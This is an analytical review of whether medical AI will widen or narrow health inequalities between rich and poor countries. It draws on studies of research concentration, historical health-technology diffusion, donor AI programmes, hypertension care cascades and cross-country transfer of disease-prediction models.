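Yu and Zhai describe an "AI deployment paradox" in *Use of artificial intelligence to address health disparities in low- and middle-income countries* (2024). As Creary (2026) summarises it in *AI Integration in Low-Resource Settings*, countries adopt AI to reduce health inequities, but existing inequalities affect its data, training and development, so it can make the inequities worse. Sasu, Agbettor and colleagues (2026) argue more narrowly in *Can artificial intelligence bridge critical gaps in hypertension prediction and risk assessment* that a model trained on poor data reproduces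 the gaps in those data, performs badly and may then amplify disparities.

The paradox goes beyond health data poverty because it applies even to a country that trains a model on its own records. If a hospital's records cover mainly patients who could pay, a locally trained model will learn mainly about them. Yu and Zhai also doubt whether AI is always worth the scarce money it takes, and they fear "technological colonisation", in which rich countries impose their standards on poorer ones without regard to cultural and economic differences. Their article, a thematic analysis of ethical issues, sorts and explains ways AI could do harm but does not measure how often it does.

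### When a need score measures access to care

In *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?*, published by Wits University on 24 November 2026, Rennie Naidoo argues that a score of health need can look objective and yet depend on which patients can get to a clinic and which clinics have digital systems. Rural and poorer patients have less access to care, and their records often do not follow them when they move between clinics or provinces, so they look healthier in the data than they are.

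Naidoo's main example comes from the United States. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that selected patients for additional care, using healthcare spending to measure medical need. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores, and fewer of them qualified for the extra care.

Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes, and hospitals spent $9,000 on one last year and $5,000 on the other. An algorithm that predicts spending will rank the first woman higher, which is correct as a prediction of spending. Even if it predicted every patient's spending perfectly, it could still direct help to the wrong people, so more data would not fix the problem. This is a different fault from Delphi-2M's learned missingness.

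The same confusion could affect decisions between countries. Tanzania's routine reports, for example, miss most newborn deaths. If an international donor ranked countries by need using an AI system that relied on routine reports, Tanzania could rank below countries that had fewer newborn deaths but counted them better. The donor would then send those countries money that Tanzania needed more.

Naidoo's argument rests on a conceptual framework, developed with Shiven Naidoo, a doctoral student in bioinformatics, rather than on a test of a particular tool in southern Africa. The framework explains how a need score can go wrong, and the American case shows that one did, but how often this happens in African health systems is still unknown. Naidoo also thinks the fault can be corrected. Developers could test a screening tool in the rural and urban clinics that will use it, see where it misses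 more cases, and adjust its criteria before wider use.

### How an early lead could grow

A delay of a few years would do limited harm if poorer countries then caught up. The more worrying possibility is a cycle that keeps them behind:

1. Developers build tools where the data are.
2. The tools work best for patients like those who supplied the data.
3. Hospitals that serve such patients buy the tools, and their money pays for further development.
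4. Each use produces new records, which developers use to improve the next version.

There is good evidence that developers build tools where data are available. Delphi-2M, DT-Transformer and Comet, for example, were trained on British or American records. There is also some evidence that tools work best where they were developed. Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, found that AI was more accurate than clinicians in the country or city where it was developed, but not elsewhere.

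The evidence that money goes where AI is more accurate is weaker, and is mostly reasoning about costs. According to the review *Medical AI across Data Regimes to Promote Proactive Health*, the tools need reliable digital infrastructure, skilled staff and sustained investment. Without these, a tool may be unavailable, hard to maintain or badly integrated into care. In *I Hope You Are Doing Well*, Amirfar (2026) fears the same division within the United States, between rich health systems and safety-net hospitals, which serve patients who often cannot pay. Amirfar, whose own hospital is a safety-net hospital, thinks AI could become either "medicine's great equalizer or its newest social determinant of health".

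AI use and data can reinforce each other. Epic, for example, offers its prediction models to organisations that contribute records, so the hospitals that get the tool also supply the data for its successor. Something similar seems to be happening among Chinese hospitals. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, on hospitals' use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes leading hospitals with years of accumulated clinical data as being at the forefront of deployment. It calls for measures to stop the technological gap between leading and local hospitals from growing.

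Researchers in countries with few hospital records could catch up more easily if they could use the data behind existing models. Otokiti, Shih and Williams (2025), in *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, reviewed 390 studies of AI that directly affects patient care and found that only 16% of the models used open data. To retrain any of the other models or check its results, a team in Nairobi or Dhaka would need permission from whoever owns the records.

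The cycle would weaken if extra data improved the models less and less, because latecomers could then catch up with far fewer records. Evidence from disease-trajectory models is mixed. Adding patients did little to improve DT-Transformer's longer-range predictions, but Epic's models kept improving with scale.

### What happened with earlier health technologies

In 1971 Julian Tudor Hart, a family doctor in a Welsh mining village, published what he called the inverse care law, which holds that the supply of good medical care tends to fall as a population's need for it rises (Warren, 2018, *Julian Tudor Hart*). Hart added that the law applies more fully where market forces have more influence over medical care. If he was right, how companies sell AI matters as much as how well it works. Access to a tool that hospitals buy on the open market should follow the inverse care law more closely than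 access to one that a public health service provides to everyone.

The inverse equity hypothesis describes how the inequity in Hart's law changes over time. In *Explaining trends in inequities*, Victora, Vaughan and colleagues (2000) proposed that new health programmes first reach people of higher socioeconomic status and only later reach the poor. Inequity ratios therefore rise at first, then fall once the rich have reached the lowest currently achievable rates of illness and death and the poor gain more access.

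Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 rich children in a country die, and 60 of every 1,000 poor children, a ratio of 3. A new treatment halves deaths among the rich, to 10, before it reaches the poor, and the ratio rises to 6. When the treatment later halves deaths among the poor, to 30, the ratio returns to 3. It falls below 3 only if deaths among the poor keep declining after the rich have no more to gain.

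Victora and colleagues tested the hypothesis on three datasets on child health in Brazil. The ratios between rich and poor sometimes improved and sometimes worsened over time, as expected under the hypothesis, while health improved in absolute terms for both groups.

In a later, larger test, *The Inverse Equity Hypothesis* (Victora, Joseph and colleagues, 2017) used 286 national surveys from 89 LMICs, conducted between 1993 and 2015, to compare how many women in each wealth fifth gave birth in a health facility. The absolute gap between rich and poor was widest when about half of a country's births took place in a facility. Below that level, the wealthiest fifth pulled far ahead of everyone else. Once national coverage reached 60% or more, the poorest fifth usually lagged behind everyone else.

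Most clinical AI is at an early stage of adoption, when this hypothesis predicts a growing gap even for a technology that eventually reaches everybody. A few years of widening would therefore not prove that AI widens the gap permanently. The dispute is about whether the poor will later catch up.

In several countries the poor did catch up, at least partly. *Coverage and equity in reproductive and maternal health interventions in Brazil* covers 1986 to 2013, when Brazil set up its public Unified Health System. The share of births in a health facility rose by an average of 1.29 percentage points a year among the poorest fifth of women and by 0.03 points among the wealthiest fifth, who presumably had little room for improvement. The use of modern contraceptives rose by 1.74 points a year among the poorest and 0.25 among the wealthiest. The gaps narrowed more in absolute than in relative terms.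 In the largest cities of 38 sub-Saharan African countries, coverage of most maternal and child health services also grew faster among the poor than among other residents, according to *Coverage, Trends, and Inequalities of Maternal, Newborn, and Child Health Indicators*.

Services that require repeated visits seem to reach the poor less well. *Inequities in maternal and child health outcomes and interventions in Ghana* found no wealth gradient in basic childhood vaccination or in sleeping under insecticide-treated bed nets, but a steep one in skilled care at birth and an even steeper one in caesarean sections. *Inequalities in reproductive, maternal, newborn and child health in Vietnam* found that the most unequal services were those that take several contacts with a clinic, such as four or more antenatal visits, while vaccination was among the most equal. The African cities followed the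 same pattern, since four or more antenatal visits was the one service whose coverage did not grow faster among the poor.

Disease prediction with a model like Delphi-2M resembles antenatal care more than vaccination. A patient needs repeated visits to build up the medical history the model uses, then tests, drugs and further visits to prevent the disease it predicts. If the pattern in Ghana and Vietnam holds, such a tool would spread to poorer patients more slowly than a vaccine.

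In the Vietnamese study, inequalities in the coverage of health services generally fell between 1997 and 2006, while inequalities in health outcomes generally rose. More equal coverage did not by itself make health more equal, perhaps because income, housing and the quality of care also matter. The gap in deaths could therefore grow even if poorer hospitals adopted AI as fast as rich ones.

These cases all concern rich and poor people within one country, and applying them to rich and poor countries by analogy probably understates the difficulty. Brazil's government could build a health service for its own poor and pay for it from national taxes, but no government has a duty to do the same for another country's patients. According to the Clinton Health Access Initiative's *AI for Health*, earlier health innovations took decades to reach the people who needed them in Africa and parts of Asia,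 and AI tools could follow the same pattern "without deliberate action".

Poorer countries may also find it harder to catch up with AI than with a vaccine. A prediction model might become better suited to rich patients if developers keep retraining it on the people who already use it, whereas a measles vaccine doesn't become better suited to rich children because they received it first. The inverse equity hypothesis also assumes that the rich reach a limit beyond which their health hardly improves. If AI keeps raising that limit, with a new and better tool every few years, each tool could open a new gap before the previous one has closed.

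### Where the research takes place

The argument that AI will widen the gap starts from the premise that developers build and test medical AI mostly in richer countries, and Chen, Li and Lin provide the most detailed figures. To find out which patients had access to medical AI that regulators had approved or clinics were already using, they used language models to screen 296,499 articles on AI from 1998 to January 2024. They found 510 studies of such tools and dropped 339 that lacked enough information on patients or performance, leaving 171 studies with 209,772 patients.

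Of these studies, 164 drew their patients from a single country. Their distribution by the country's income group was as follows, with the numbers of studies worked out from the percentages:

| Income group of the patients' country | Share of studies | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| High | 62.2% | 102 |
| Upper-middle | 32.9% | 54 |
| Lower-middle | 4.9% | 8 |
| Low | 0% | 0 |

High-income and upper-middle-income countries supplied 95.1% of the patient groups. The other 4.9% came from lower-middle-income countries and none came from low-income countries, though these two categories of country together have nearly half of the world's people.

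LMICs as a whole, a group that includes upper-middle-income countries, supplied 62 of the 164 studies (38%), but 47 of those came from China. All other LMICs, including India and those in Africa and Latin America, supplied about 15. On this evidence, the main divide is between a few countries with large research systems and everyone else, rather than between high-income countries and LMICs.

Most of the models (81.1%) worked from scans, endoscopy, tissue samples or similar tests, so a hospital needs the equipment for those tests before it can use these models. Even in China and the United States, the patients came mostly from affluent regions or cities.

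Chen, Li and Lin count only published studies, all of them in English, so their figures leave out hospitals that use a tool without writing about it. They argue that the places able to run validation studies are usually also the first to adopt the tools, which would make studies a reasonable stand-in for access. That is plausible, but it is an assumption. Their search also ended in January 2024, so it missed most medical uses of LLMs. *Large language models and global health equity* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the development and deployment of LLMs have remained heavily concentrated in high-income countries, although Chinese hospitals' use of DeepSeek is a large exception.

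Other counts are similar. An earlier review by Celi and colleagues, *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* (2022), looked for bias in medical AI worldwide. Among the studies that Otokiti and colleagues reviewed, 126 models came from China, Taiwan or Hong Kong, 86 from the European Union and 70 from the United States. India and Pakistan together had eight, and no African country or region had its own category. Otokiti and colleagues acknowledge that their sample under-represents Africa and the Middle East, so the true African share is probably higher than their list suggests. They also found that 84% of the studies did not report the racial composition of the training data, so a health ministry in Malawi considering one of these models could not easily tell whether it was trained on data from patients like Malawi's.

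The research on high blood pressure is especially thin. About two-thirds of the 1.4 billion adults with the condition live in LMICs, but when Sasu and colleagues searched 1,371 papers for studies that used AI and local data to predict or assess it in those countries, only five qualified. Three of the five used data from between 352 and 800 people, in Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. The largest used household surveys of 818,603 people in Bangladesh, Nepal and India, which recorded each person only once and so do not show how disease develops over time. The models' reported accuracies ranged from 78% to 97%, but the highest figure came from the Nigerian study of 800 people. Sasu and colleagues list that study's weaknesses as including its small dataset and the risk that the model had fitted quirks in the data.

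*Will Artificial Intelligence Augment Global Health Inequalities?* (Cleland and colleagues, May 2026) mapped 6,362 papers on AI in eye care against each country's prevalence of blindness and number of eye doctors. The International Centre for Eye Health summarises it in *Could AI widen global health inequalities?* (2026). China produced 1,824 of the papers and the United States 1,225, together almost half. Most of the research took place in countries with more eye doctors, while many countries with a high burden of blindness produced little. Such countries might gain the most from AI that lets other health workers do some of a specialist's tasks. Tanzania has 1.3 doctors of all kinds per 10,000 people, compared with around 33 in the UK.

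China and India were exceptions. India, a lower-middle-income country, produced 431 papers, more than the UK's 216. Cleland and colleagues attribute the two countries' output to investment in digital infrastructure, technical skills and national AI strategies, and conclude that other LMICs could do the same with deliberate investment. India's output weakens any claim that low income alone keeps a country out of AI research, although few poor countries have a comparable population or technology industry.

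Cleland and colleagues call their findings a warning signal and say they do not show that AI is already increasing health inequality. Counts of papers show where research takes place, but not which hospitals use the tools or whether patients live longer as a result. The evidence for widening in general is also indirect. It combines counts of studies, the history of other technologies and reasoning about incentives, without measurements of how AI has changed the difference in death rates between countries. According to *Promise to Practice* (2026), a review by global health researchers, the benefits of AI in health remain "unevenly distributed and insufficiently evaluated". The United Nations Development Programme's 2025 Human Development Report, as Creary summarises it, also leaves the direction open, because it treats AI's social effects as depending partly on the institutions, policies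 and power structures of the places that adopt it.

### An invented example of a widening gap

Whether AI widens the gap also depends on how one measures it, as an example with two invented countries can show. Suppose that a prediction tool finds people who have a treatable disease. The number of lives that it saves each year is roughly:

lives saved = avoidable deaths × reach × gain in detection × share treated

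Avoidable deaths are the yearly deaths per 100,000 people that timely treatment would have prevented. Reach is the share of people at risk whom the tool assesses. The gain in detection is the share of cases that the tool finds in time and that doctors would not have found without it. The share treated is the proportion of these patients who get effective treatment.

In this invented example, 100 of every 100,000 people in the rich country die avoidably each year, compared with 400 in the poor country. The absolute gap is 300 deaths per 100,000 people, and the relative gap is a ratio of 4. The table shows what happens when both countries get the tool, first with low reach and little treatment in the poor country, and then with the same reach and treatment as in the rich one.

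| | Rich country | Poor country | Poor country with the rich country's reach and treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable deaths before, per 100,000 | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Reach | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Gain in detection | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share treated | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Lives saved, per 100,000 | 10.8 | 1.6 | 21.6 |
| Avoidable deaths after, per 100,000 | 89.2 | 398.4 | 378.4 |
| Absolute gap after | | 309.2 | 289.2 |
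| Ratio after | | 4.47 | 4.24 |

When the tool reaches few people and little treatment is available, the poor country saves about a seventh as many lives as the rich one, despite having four times as many avoidable deaths. Both the absolute gap and the ratio between the countries grow, although nobody in the poor country is worse off. With better reach and treatment, the poor country saves twice as many lives as the rich one, and the absolute gap shrinks from 300 to 289.2. The ratio still rises, from 4 to 4.24, because the tool prevents 10.8% of avoidable deaths in the rich country and only 5.4% in the poor one.

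The absolute gap shrinks if the tool saves more than 10.8 lives per 100,000 people in the poor country, which is 2.7% of its avoidable deaths. The ratio falls only if the tool prevents more than 10.8% of them. Between 2.7% and 10.8%, AI narrows the gap by the absolute measure but widens it by the ratio. This range is wider for countries with more avoidable deaths, because 10.8 lives per 100,000 is then a smaller percentage of those deaths. Someone who cares most about the number of people who die may prefer the absolute measure, while someone who asks whether people in poor countries are getting an equal share of progress may prefer the ratio.

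The example assumes that the tool adds less in the poor country because it was trained on other people's records. It might add more there, since doctors are scarce and miss more cases, but it would have to find an extra 67.5% of cases to save as many lives as it does in the rich country, given a reach of 0.1 and a share treated of 0.4.

The formula also leaves out the tool's cost. According to *Building health systems capable of leveraging AI*, AI cannot work effectively or ethically where basic care lacks staff and equipment, and spending on it there may misallocate resources and do more harm than good. In the invented poor country, the tool saves 1.6 lives per 100,000. If spending the same money on nurses and drugs would have saved two, buying the tool saves 0.4 fewer lives per 100,000.

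In the poor country, doubling only the gain in detection to 0.2, as better local data might, would raise the lives saved from 1.6 to 3.2. Raising only the share treated to 0.9 would save 3.6, and raising only the reach to 0.6 would save 9.6. None of these changes alone would stop the absolute gap from widening.

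## The case that AI can narrow the gap, and the case that records are not the main obstacle

A prediction tool does little for a poor country if it reaches few people or if doctors cannot treat the cases it finds. Some people think newer AI tools can help patients who rarely see a doctor, without needing hospital records. Others think the shortage of treatment matters far more than the shortage of records.

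### AI helps most where clinicians are scarcest

Bill Gates, the Microsoft co-founder who chairs the Gates Foundation, is probably the best-known supporter of the view that AI can narrow the health gap. The argument is that a tool's benefit depends on the care patients would get without it. Suppose a program gives the right advice in 70% of difficult cases. A specialist who is right in 80% gains little from it, but a village health worker who is right in 40% could improve a great deal by following it. The same program could be useless in Copenhagen and valuable in rural Rwanda, even if it worked somewhat worse in Rwanda.

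At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Peter Sands, head of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, described how the fund and the government of Chad use AI to screen Sudanese refugees for tuberculosis (Jerving, 2026, *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health*). The camps had no radiologists, so without the software nobody would have interpreted the screening. The Global Fund has invested about $170 million in AI-based tuberculosis screening over four years.

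Sub-Saharan Africa is short of nearly 6 million health workers according to Gates (2026), in *Expanding access to health care through AI*, or about 5.6 million according to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026). Rwanda has one health worker per 1,000 people, while WHO recommends about four. Gates says closing that gap would take 180 years at the current pace.

Supporters also point to deaths among people who do reach a clinic. *How adaptive AI is helping stretched health systems do more with less*, a World Economic Forum article that the vaccine alliance Gavi republished in December 2026, cites WHO's estimate that unsafe, late or ineffective care causes 5.7 to 8.4 million deaths a year. That is roughly 9% to 14% of all deaths worldwide, and more than tuberculosis, malaria and HIV cause together. Gates, who uses a rounded version of the estimate, notes that it leaves out the millions who die without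 getting any care.

AI could not prevent all of these deaths, because some of the patients presumably needed a drug that the clinic had run out of or a surgeon who was hours away. The estimate is better read as an upper limit on the number of lives that good advice could save. But even a tenth of it would be more than half a million lives a year.

### Tools that need no local records

A model such as Delphi-2M can predict little about a patient who has no recorded history. An LLM has learned general medicine from its training text, so a health worker can describe a child's fever and fast breathing and get a list of likely causes and danger signs. The health worker can do this without the child's earlier records or a national archive of hospital files.

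The Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026) describes Gaudence Ngendahayo, a community health worker in Mwulire, Rwanda, who goes from house to house deciding whether a fever can wait or a child needs a clinic, often without tests or a doctor to consult. Gates, who wrote the introduction, imagines that a phone could help a worker like her recognise a dangerous pattern, know when to refer a patient and anticipate which medicines will run out.

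Gates and Sands go further and think that poorer countries could adopt medical AI faster than rich ones, which is known in development as leapfrogging. Health workers in rich countries may resist software that threatens their jobs, whereas many posts in poor countries were never filled. A country with few computer systems could also design its clinics around AI from the start. Gates described a patient who talks to an AI application at home, arrives at a clinic where the doctor already has a summary, and asks the application follow-up questions after the visit. If the clinic kept those summaries, it would begin to build the records it lacks.

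AI tools that don't need an archive of hospital records can still need local data. More than 90% of the data behind early LLMs came from English-language sources, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026), and the foundation says that effective tools require data and expertise from the places they serve. A Rwandan health worker who speaks Kinyarwanda needs a model that understands Kinyarwanda, but a language dataset is easier to assemble than forty years of linked hospital records.

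### What Gates and others have committed

At a meeting in Rwanda on 22 July 2026, Gates called for AI to reach Africa early in its development. According to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026), he warned that introducing it only after rich countries had benefited would deepen global health inequality. If things take their normal course, he said, "it will benefit a very narrow part of the world". Gates therefore accepts most of the case that AI will widen the gap, at least if the market is left alone, and concludes that donors should act before the market settles.

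The main programme for clinics is Horizon 1000, which the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced in January 2026. They committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics and the surrounding communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda and followed by Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria. That is about $50,000 per clinic, part of it in technology rather than cash. Six months after the launch, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) still described the programme as starting with a pilot in Rwanda, and gave the 2028 target but not the number of clinics reached.

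The foundation then made larger commitments. In May it announced a partnership with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, covering health, education and economic mobility, with the largest part going to health in LMICs (Quartz, 2026). In September it joined the mobile phone company MTN in a project for pregnant women in Nigeria, which has about 30% of the world's maternal deaths (Gioino, 2026, *Gates Foundation and MTN launch AI maternal health platform*). The same month it pledged at least $1 billion for AI across all its work.

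| Who | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation and OpenAI | $50 million | to 2028 | AI tools in 1,000 African clinics |
| Gates Foundation and Anthropic | $200 million | four years | Health in LMICs (largest part), education, economic mobility |
| Gates Foundation and MTN | $25 million | four years | Maternal health for 500,000 Nigerian women |
| Gates Foundation | at least $1 billion | two years | About 40% for health care, 40% for education, the rest for agriculture and digital foundations such as language datasets |

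These sums may overlap, since the $1 billion goes to partners whom the foundation already supports.

The World Economic Forum article argues that health staff in sub-Saharan Africa usually know the standards for a safe delivery or for managing stock, but struggle to keep to them every day with too few people and unreliable supplies. If that is right, an LLM that supplies medical knowledge addresses only part of the problem. The article presents "adaptive" AI, which keeps learning from its users and decides whom to contact and when, as more promising. In India, for example, a system that chose which pregnant women should get a personal call cut drop-outs from a weekly voice-message service by 31% in a seven-week study of 23,000 women.

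The article's newest evidence comes from its writers' own company, Causal Foundry, which added an adaptive layer to an app for improving clinics in Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana. Among 394 active users, interactions that help a clinic follow good practice, such as stocking a drug for bleeding after childbirth, rose by 57.6%. The result is preliminary and unpublished. Like the Indian study, it measures use of a service, and more use may or may not mean fewer deaths.

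### The risk of deploying untested tools

AI tools that are deployed early may be untested. *Artificial intelligence for strengthening healthcare systems in low- and middle-income countries* (Ciecierski-Holmes, Singh and colleagues, 2022) reviewed evaluations of AI in real use in LMICs. The review screened 1,104 records from 2009 to September 2021 and found ten studies that qualified. Eight came from upper-middle-income countries. Only one was a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the tool. In that trial, in Malawi, software that reads chest X-rays shortened the wait for tuberculosis treatment.

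Some other studies show how general medical knowledge can fail in a particular hospital. IBM's Watson for Oncology proposes cancer treatments, and its recommendations matched doctors' choices at a Chinese university hospital in 12% to 96% of cases, depending on the cancer. Some of its suggestions were too expensive, and others were unavailable locally. Doctors in rural Chinese clinics said that a decision-support system from the technology company Baidu lacked information about patients' income and insurance, and most found that entering all the required details took too long. Even a tool that needs no patient history may therefore need information about which drugs are available locally and what the patient can afford.

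Those systems predate today's LLMs, which are far more capable. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* reports that one Kenyan study found fewer documented errors with an LLM tool, while a later trial of a separate system found no significant change in treatment failure. Donors may still be promoting these tools faster than they are being tested. In February 2026 The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that the Gates Foundation was advocating generative AI while many of the tools remained largely untested. *Can artificial intelligence revolutionize healthcare in the Global South?* (2025), a review of 24 studies, concludes that applications built on rich countries' data need recalibrating before they work in poorer ones.

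A shortage of doctors and tests makes an AI tool valuable and also makes its mistakes harder to catch. A doctor in Denmark who gets odd advice from the tool can ask a colleague or order a test, while a community health worker may have nobody to ask. But if a tool does work, each year of further testing means deaths it could have prevented, mostly in poor countries. Donors can partly avoid choosing between speed and testing, because no programme can start in 1,000 clinics on the same day. If Horizon 1000 randomly chose which clinics started first, researchers could compare them with the clinics still waiting.

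### Prediction saves nobody without drugs, staff and money

Another view is that missing records are mainly a symptom of poverty. A hospital without steady electricity, enough clerks or money for computers keeps paper files, and the same poverty leaves it short of nurses and drugs. Even with every patient's complete history and a perfect forecast of who will have a stroke, it would still lack the drugs to treat those patients.

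Kenya's HIV clinics fit this explanation, since their coded records came as part of a donor-funded programme of treatment.

Few people hold this view in full, but several who are paying for AI hold a milder version. Paulin Basinga, the Gates Foundation's Africa director, told a meeting in Nairobi in November 2026 that African countries must prioritise investment in basic services and that technology could not substitute for it, according to Capital FM's *Gates Foundation Africa chief Dr. Basinga urges Africa to prioritise practical AI* (2026). Sands, though enthusiastic about AI, pointed out that many primary care clinics still have no internet or electricity, and complained of "people running around with a whole lot of hammers looking for nails".

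High blood pressure is a good test, because it is common, a cuff detects it in minutes and the drugs are old and cheap. Researchers study such diseases with a care cascade, which counts how many of the people with a disease reach each step of care. Geldsetzer, Manne-Goehler and colleagues (2019), in *The state of hypertension care in 44 low-income and middle-income countries*, combined household surveys of 1.1 million adults. For every 1,000 adults with high blood pressure, the numbers were:

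| Step | People who reach it | Lost since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has measured their blood pressure | 736 | 264 |
| They have a diagnosis | 392 | 344 |
| They receive treatment | 299 | 93 |
| Their blood pressure is under control | 103 | 196 |

WHO's *Hypertension* (2025) gives more recent, worldwide figures. It estimates that 1.4 billion adults aged 30 to 79 had high blood pressure in 2024, of whom about 56% knew they had it, 44% received treatment and 23% had it under control. These estimates include rich countries, so the difference from the survey figures is not evidence that LMICs improved.

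If an AI tool found all 608 of the undiagnosed people in the table at no cost, and clinics treated them as successfully as they treat their present patients, the number of people with their blood pressure under control would rise from 103 to about 263. Clinics would then need drugs for 763 people instead of 299. If the supply of drugs and nurses stayed the same, treatment would be the binding constraint, and the number under control would stay at about 103 however good the detection was. If detection stayed as it is and every diagnosed patient got effective treatment, 392 people would have their blood pressure under control.

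The supply of drugs limits treatment in the poorest countries. Only 28% of low-income countries reported that all the blood pressure medicines WHO recommends were generally available in pharmacies or primary care, compared with 93% of high-income countries, according to WHO's *Global report on hypertension 2025*.

The cascade does not support the treatment argument at every step, though. Most of the losses come before diagnosis, so detection is very important, but it takes a blood pressure cuff and someone to use it. A model trained on millions of hospital records would add little. AI could be more useful for the 196 patients who are treated without success, since a nurse with good advice might change the drug or the dose. Some cancers are much harder to detect than high blood pressure, and a prediction might find patients whom no simple test would.

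### What the treatment argument implies for spending

If a lack of treatment is the main obstacle to better health, a health ministry should buy drugs and pay nurses before it spends its own money on prediction. The gap formula supports the same priority where doctors treat few of the cases a tool finds, because the share treated multiplies every other term.

The argument matters more now that foreign aid has fallen. Horizon 1000 began about a year after the Trump administration closed USAID, the American aid agency (Adegoke, 2026, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*). Gates said at the launch that AI could help African health systems offset aid cuts, according to ITWeb Africa's *Gates, OpenAI unite for $50m AI health initiative in Africa*. By September the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, was more cautious, saying that efficiencies from AI cannot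 make up for the billions that governments have cut (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). Both statements can be true if AI replaces a small part of the lost aid.

This does not mean donors should cancel their AI programmes and hire nurses. Much of the money could not be spent on nurses, because Anthropic's share of its partnership consists of Claude credits and its engineers' time. The rest is small next to the need. About 40% of the foundation's $1 billion is for health, or $200 million a year for two years. Anthropic says 4.6 billion people in LMICs lack essential health services, so the health money comes to about four cents per person a year.

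A ministry that accepts a free AI tool still has to provide electricity, internet connections, devices and time for training, and may have to pay for the software when grant funding ends. Sands thinks it is easier to develop AI tools than to train people and keep them from leaving for technology companies.

AI could also affect how donors distribute money for basic care. The Center for Global Development's *Fixer or Shaper?* (2026) finds that little has been said on this question and describes two roles that AI could play in health aid. As a "Fixer", it would solve separate operational problems without changing the distribution of power. It might, for instance, help a ministry write its reports to ten donors faster. As a "Shaper", it would change who decides where the money goes, and on what basis. It might let the ministry work out its own priorities and costs well enough that donors fund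 its plan instead of their own. Only a shaper would do much about the shortage of treatment, and only if the decision-makers had reliable figures.

### What poor records hide from planners

The main weakness in the treatment argument is that it depends on reliable figures. A government can't send drugs and nurses where they will save the most lives unless it knows where people are dying. Tanzania's routine reports miss most newborn deaths, so a planner relying on them would see little reason to put more staff into newborn care. Scarce records may therefore help cause scarce treatment, as well as resulting from the same poverty.

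Rwanda is trying to use its data in this way. Its National Health Intelligence Centre, which opened in April 2025, applies AI to real-time health data to improve services, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Visits Rwanda's Health Intelligence Centre* (2026). Gates says the centre is meant to direct limited resources to where they do the most good. That seems a sensible aim in a country with one health worker per 1,000 people, but his description is not evidence that the centre has reduced deaths.

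This objection supports some kinds of hospital records more than others. A ministry can decide which district needs more nurses from accurate monthly totals and an occasional household survey, the method researchers used to measure the blood pressure cascade. To keep a patient's blood pressure under control, a clinic needs a list of its own patients that shows who has missed a visit or needs a higher dose. Neither task requires the decades of linked, coded diagnoses used to train a disease-trajectory model. Someone could therefore believe that better records would save many lives in Kenya but doubt that a Kenyan version of Delphi-2M would.

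### Three questions of fact

People who expect AI to widen the gap, those who expect it to narrow the gap and those who think treatment matters most would weigh some things differently even if they knew all the facts. But much of their disagreement depends on three questions that evidence can answer:

1. **Do models transfer?** If a model trained on British or American records predicts illness about as well in Kenya, a country can benefit without an archive of its own, and health data poverty matters much less.
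2. **Can poorer countries create the missing records, or find a substitute for them?** If they can do it at a price they can afford, the lead of countries like Denmark may be temporary. If the work takes decades and competes with drugs for money, the treatment argument becomes stronger.
3. **Do tools that need no patient history improve health?** If they do, Gates's case for early deployment holds even if models do not transfer and the records never appear. If clinicians get better advice and their patients do no better, the likeliest explanations are that the advice was not what the patients lacked, or that nobody could act on it.

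## Whether models built in rich countries work in poorer ones

A country with few hospital records could still benefit from disease prediction if models trained elsewhere worked on its patients. Most tests have moved models between rich countries, which have the records needed to check the predictions, and only a few have tried a poorer country. Some models lost almost no accuracy in a new country, while others failed almost completely. Differences in how hospitals keep records and which patients they see seem to affect accuracy at least as much as national income does.

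### Moves between rich countries

Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M on British volunteers and tested it, without retraining, on 1.93 million people who were living in Denmark and aged 50 to 80 on 1 January 2016. They gave the model each person's diagnoses up to that date and compared its predictions with new diagnoses in 2017, leaving out 2016 so that the model got less credit for diseases doctors were already investigating. The average AUC across 796 diseases was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a matching test on UK Biobank. The model mostly predicted the same diseases well in both countries.

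The Danish registers lack lifestyle data, which alone could explain much of the model's small loss in performance. The test was easy in other ways, because the researchers matched the age range to UK Biobank's and removed any disease codes that UK Biobank did not contain. Denmark and the UK also both offer free hospital care and diagnose much the same diseases. Most Kenyans are under 50, so even a perfect result in Denmark would leave the model untested on people their age.

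The 0.67 may also overstate how well the model predicts disease. In their main British validation, Shmatko and colleagues compared people only with others of similar age, but they describe no such matching for the 2017 test. If they did not match by age, part of the score reflects that people of 79 fall ill more often than people of 51, as they do in every country.

Disease patterns also look similar in different rich countries. Einsiedler, Ledebur and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Multimorbidity Models Across Countries*, studied multimorbidity, the presence of several chronic diseases in one person, among 5.1 million Austrians and 3.2 million Danes. For each person and year, they recorded which of 131 disease groups a hospital had diagnosed by then. An algorithm sorted these yearly records into 132 clusters for each country, such as people with joint disease but no heart disease. The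 researchers then assigned each Danish record to both a Danish and an Austrian cluster. Among Danish records with at least one diagnosis, 85.7% fell into the Austrian cluster that best matched their Danish one.

Einsiedler and colleagues also report an adjusted Rand index of 0.998, where 1 means identical groupings. This figure is less impressive than it looks because about 72% of the Danish records belong to people without any diagnosis, whom both models put in a single cluster by definition. If the index includes those records, it would exceed 0.98 even if the two models disagreed about everybody else. The 85.7% is a better guide and is still high.

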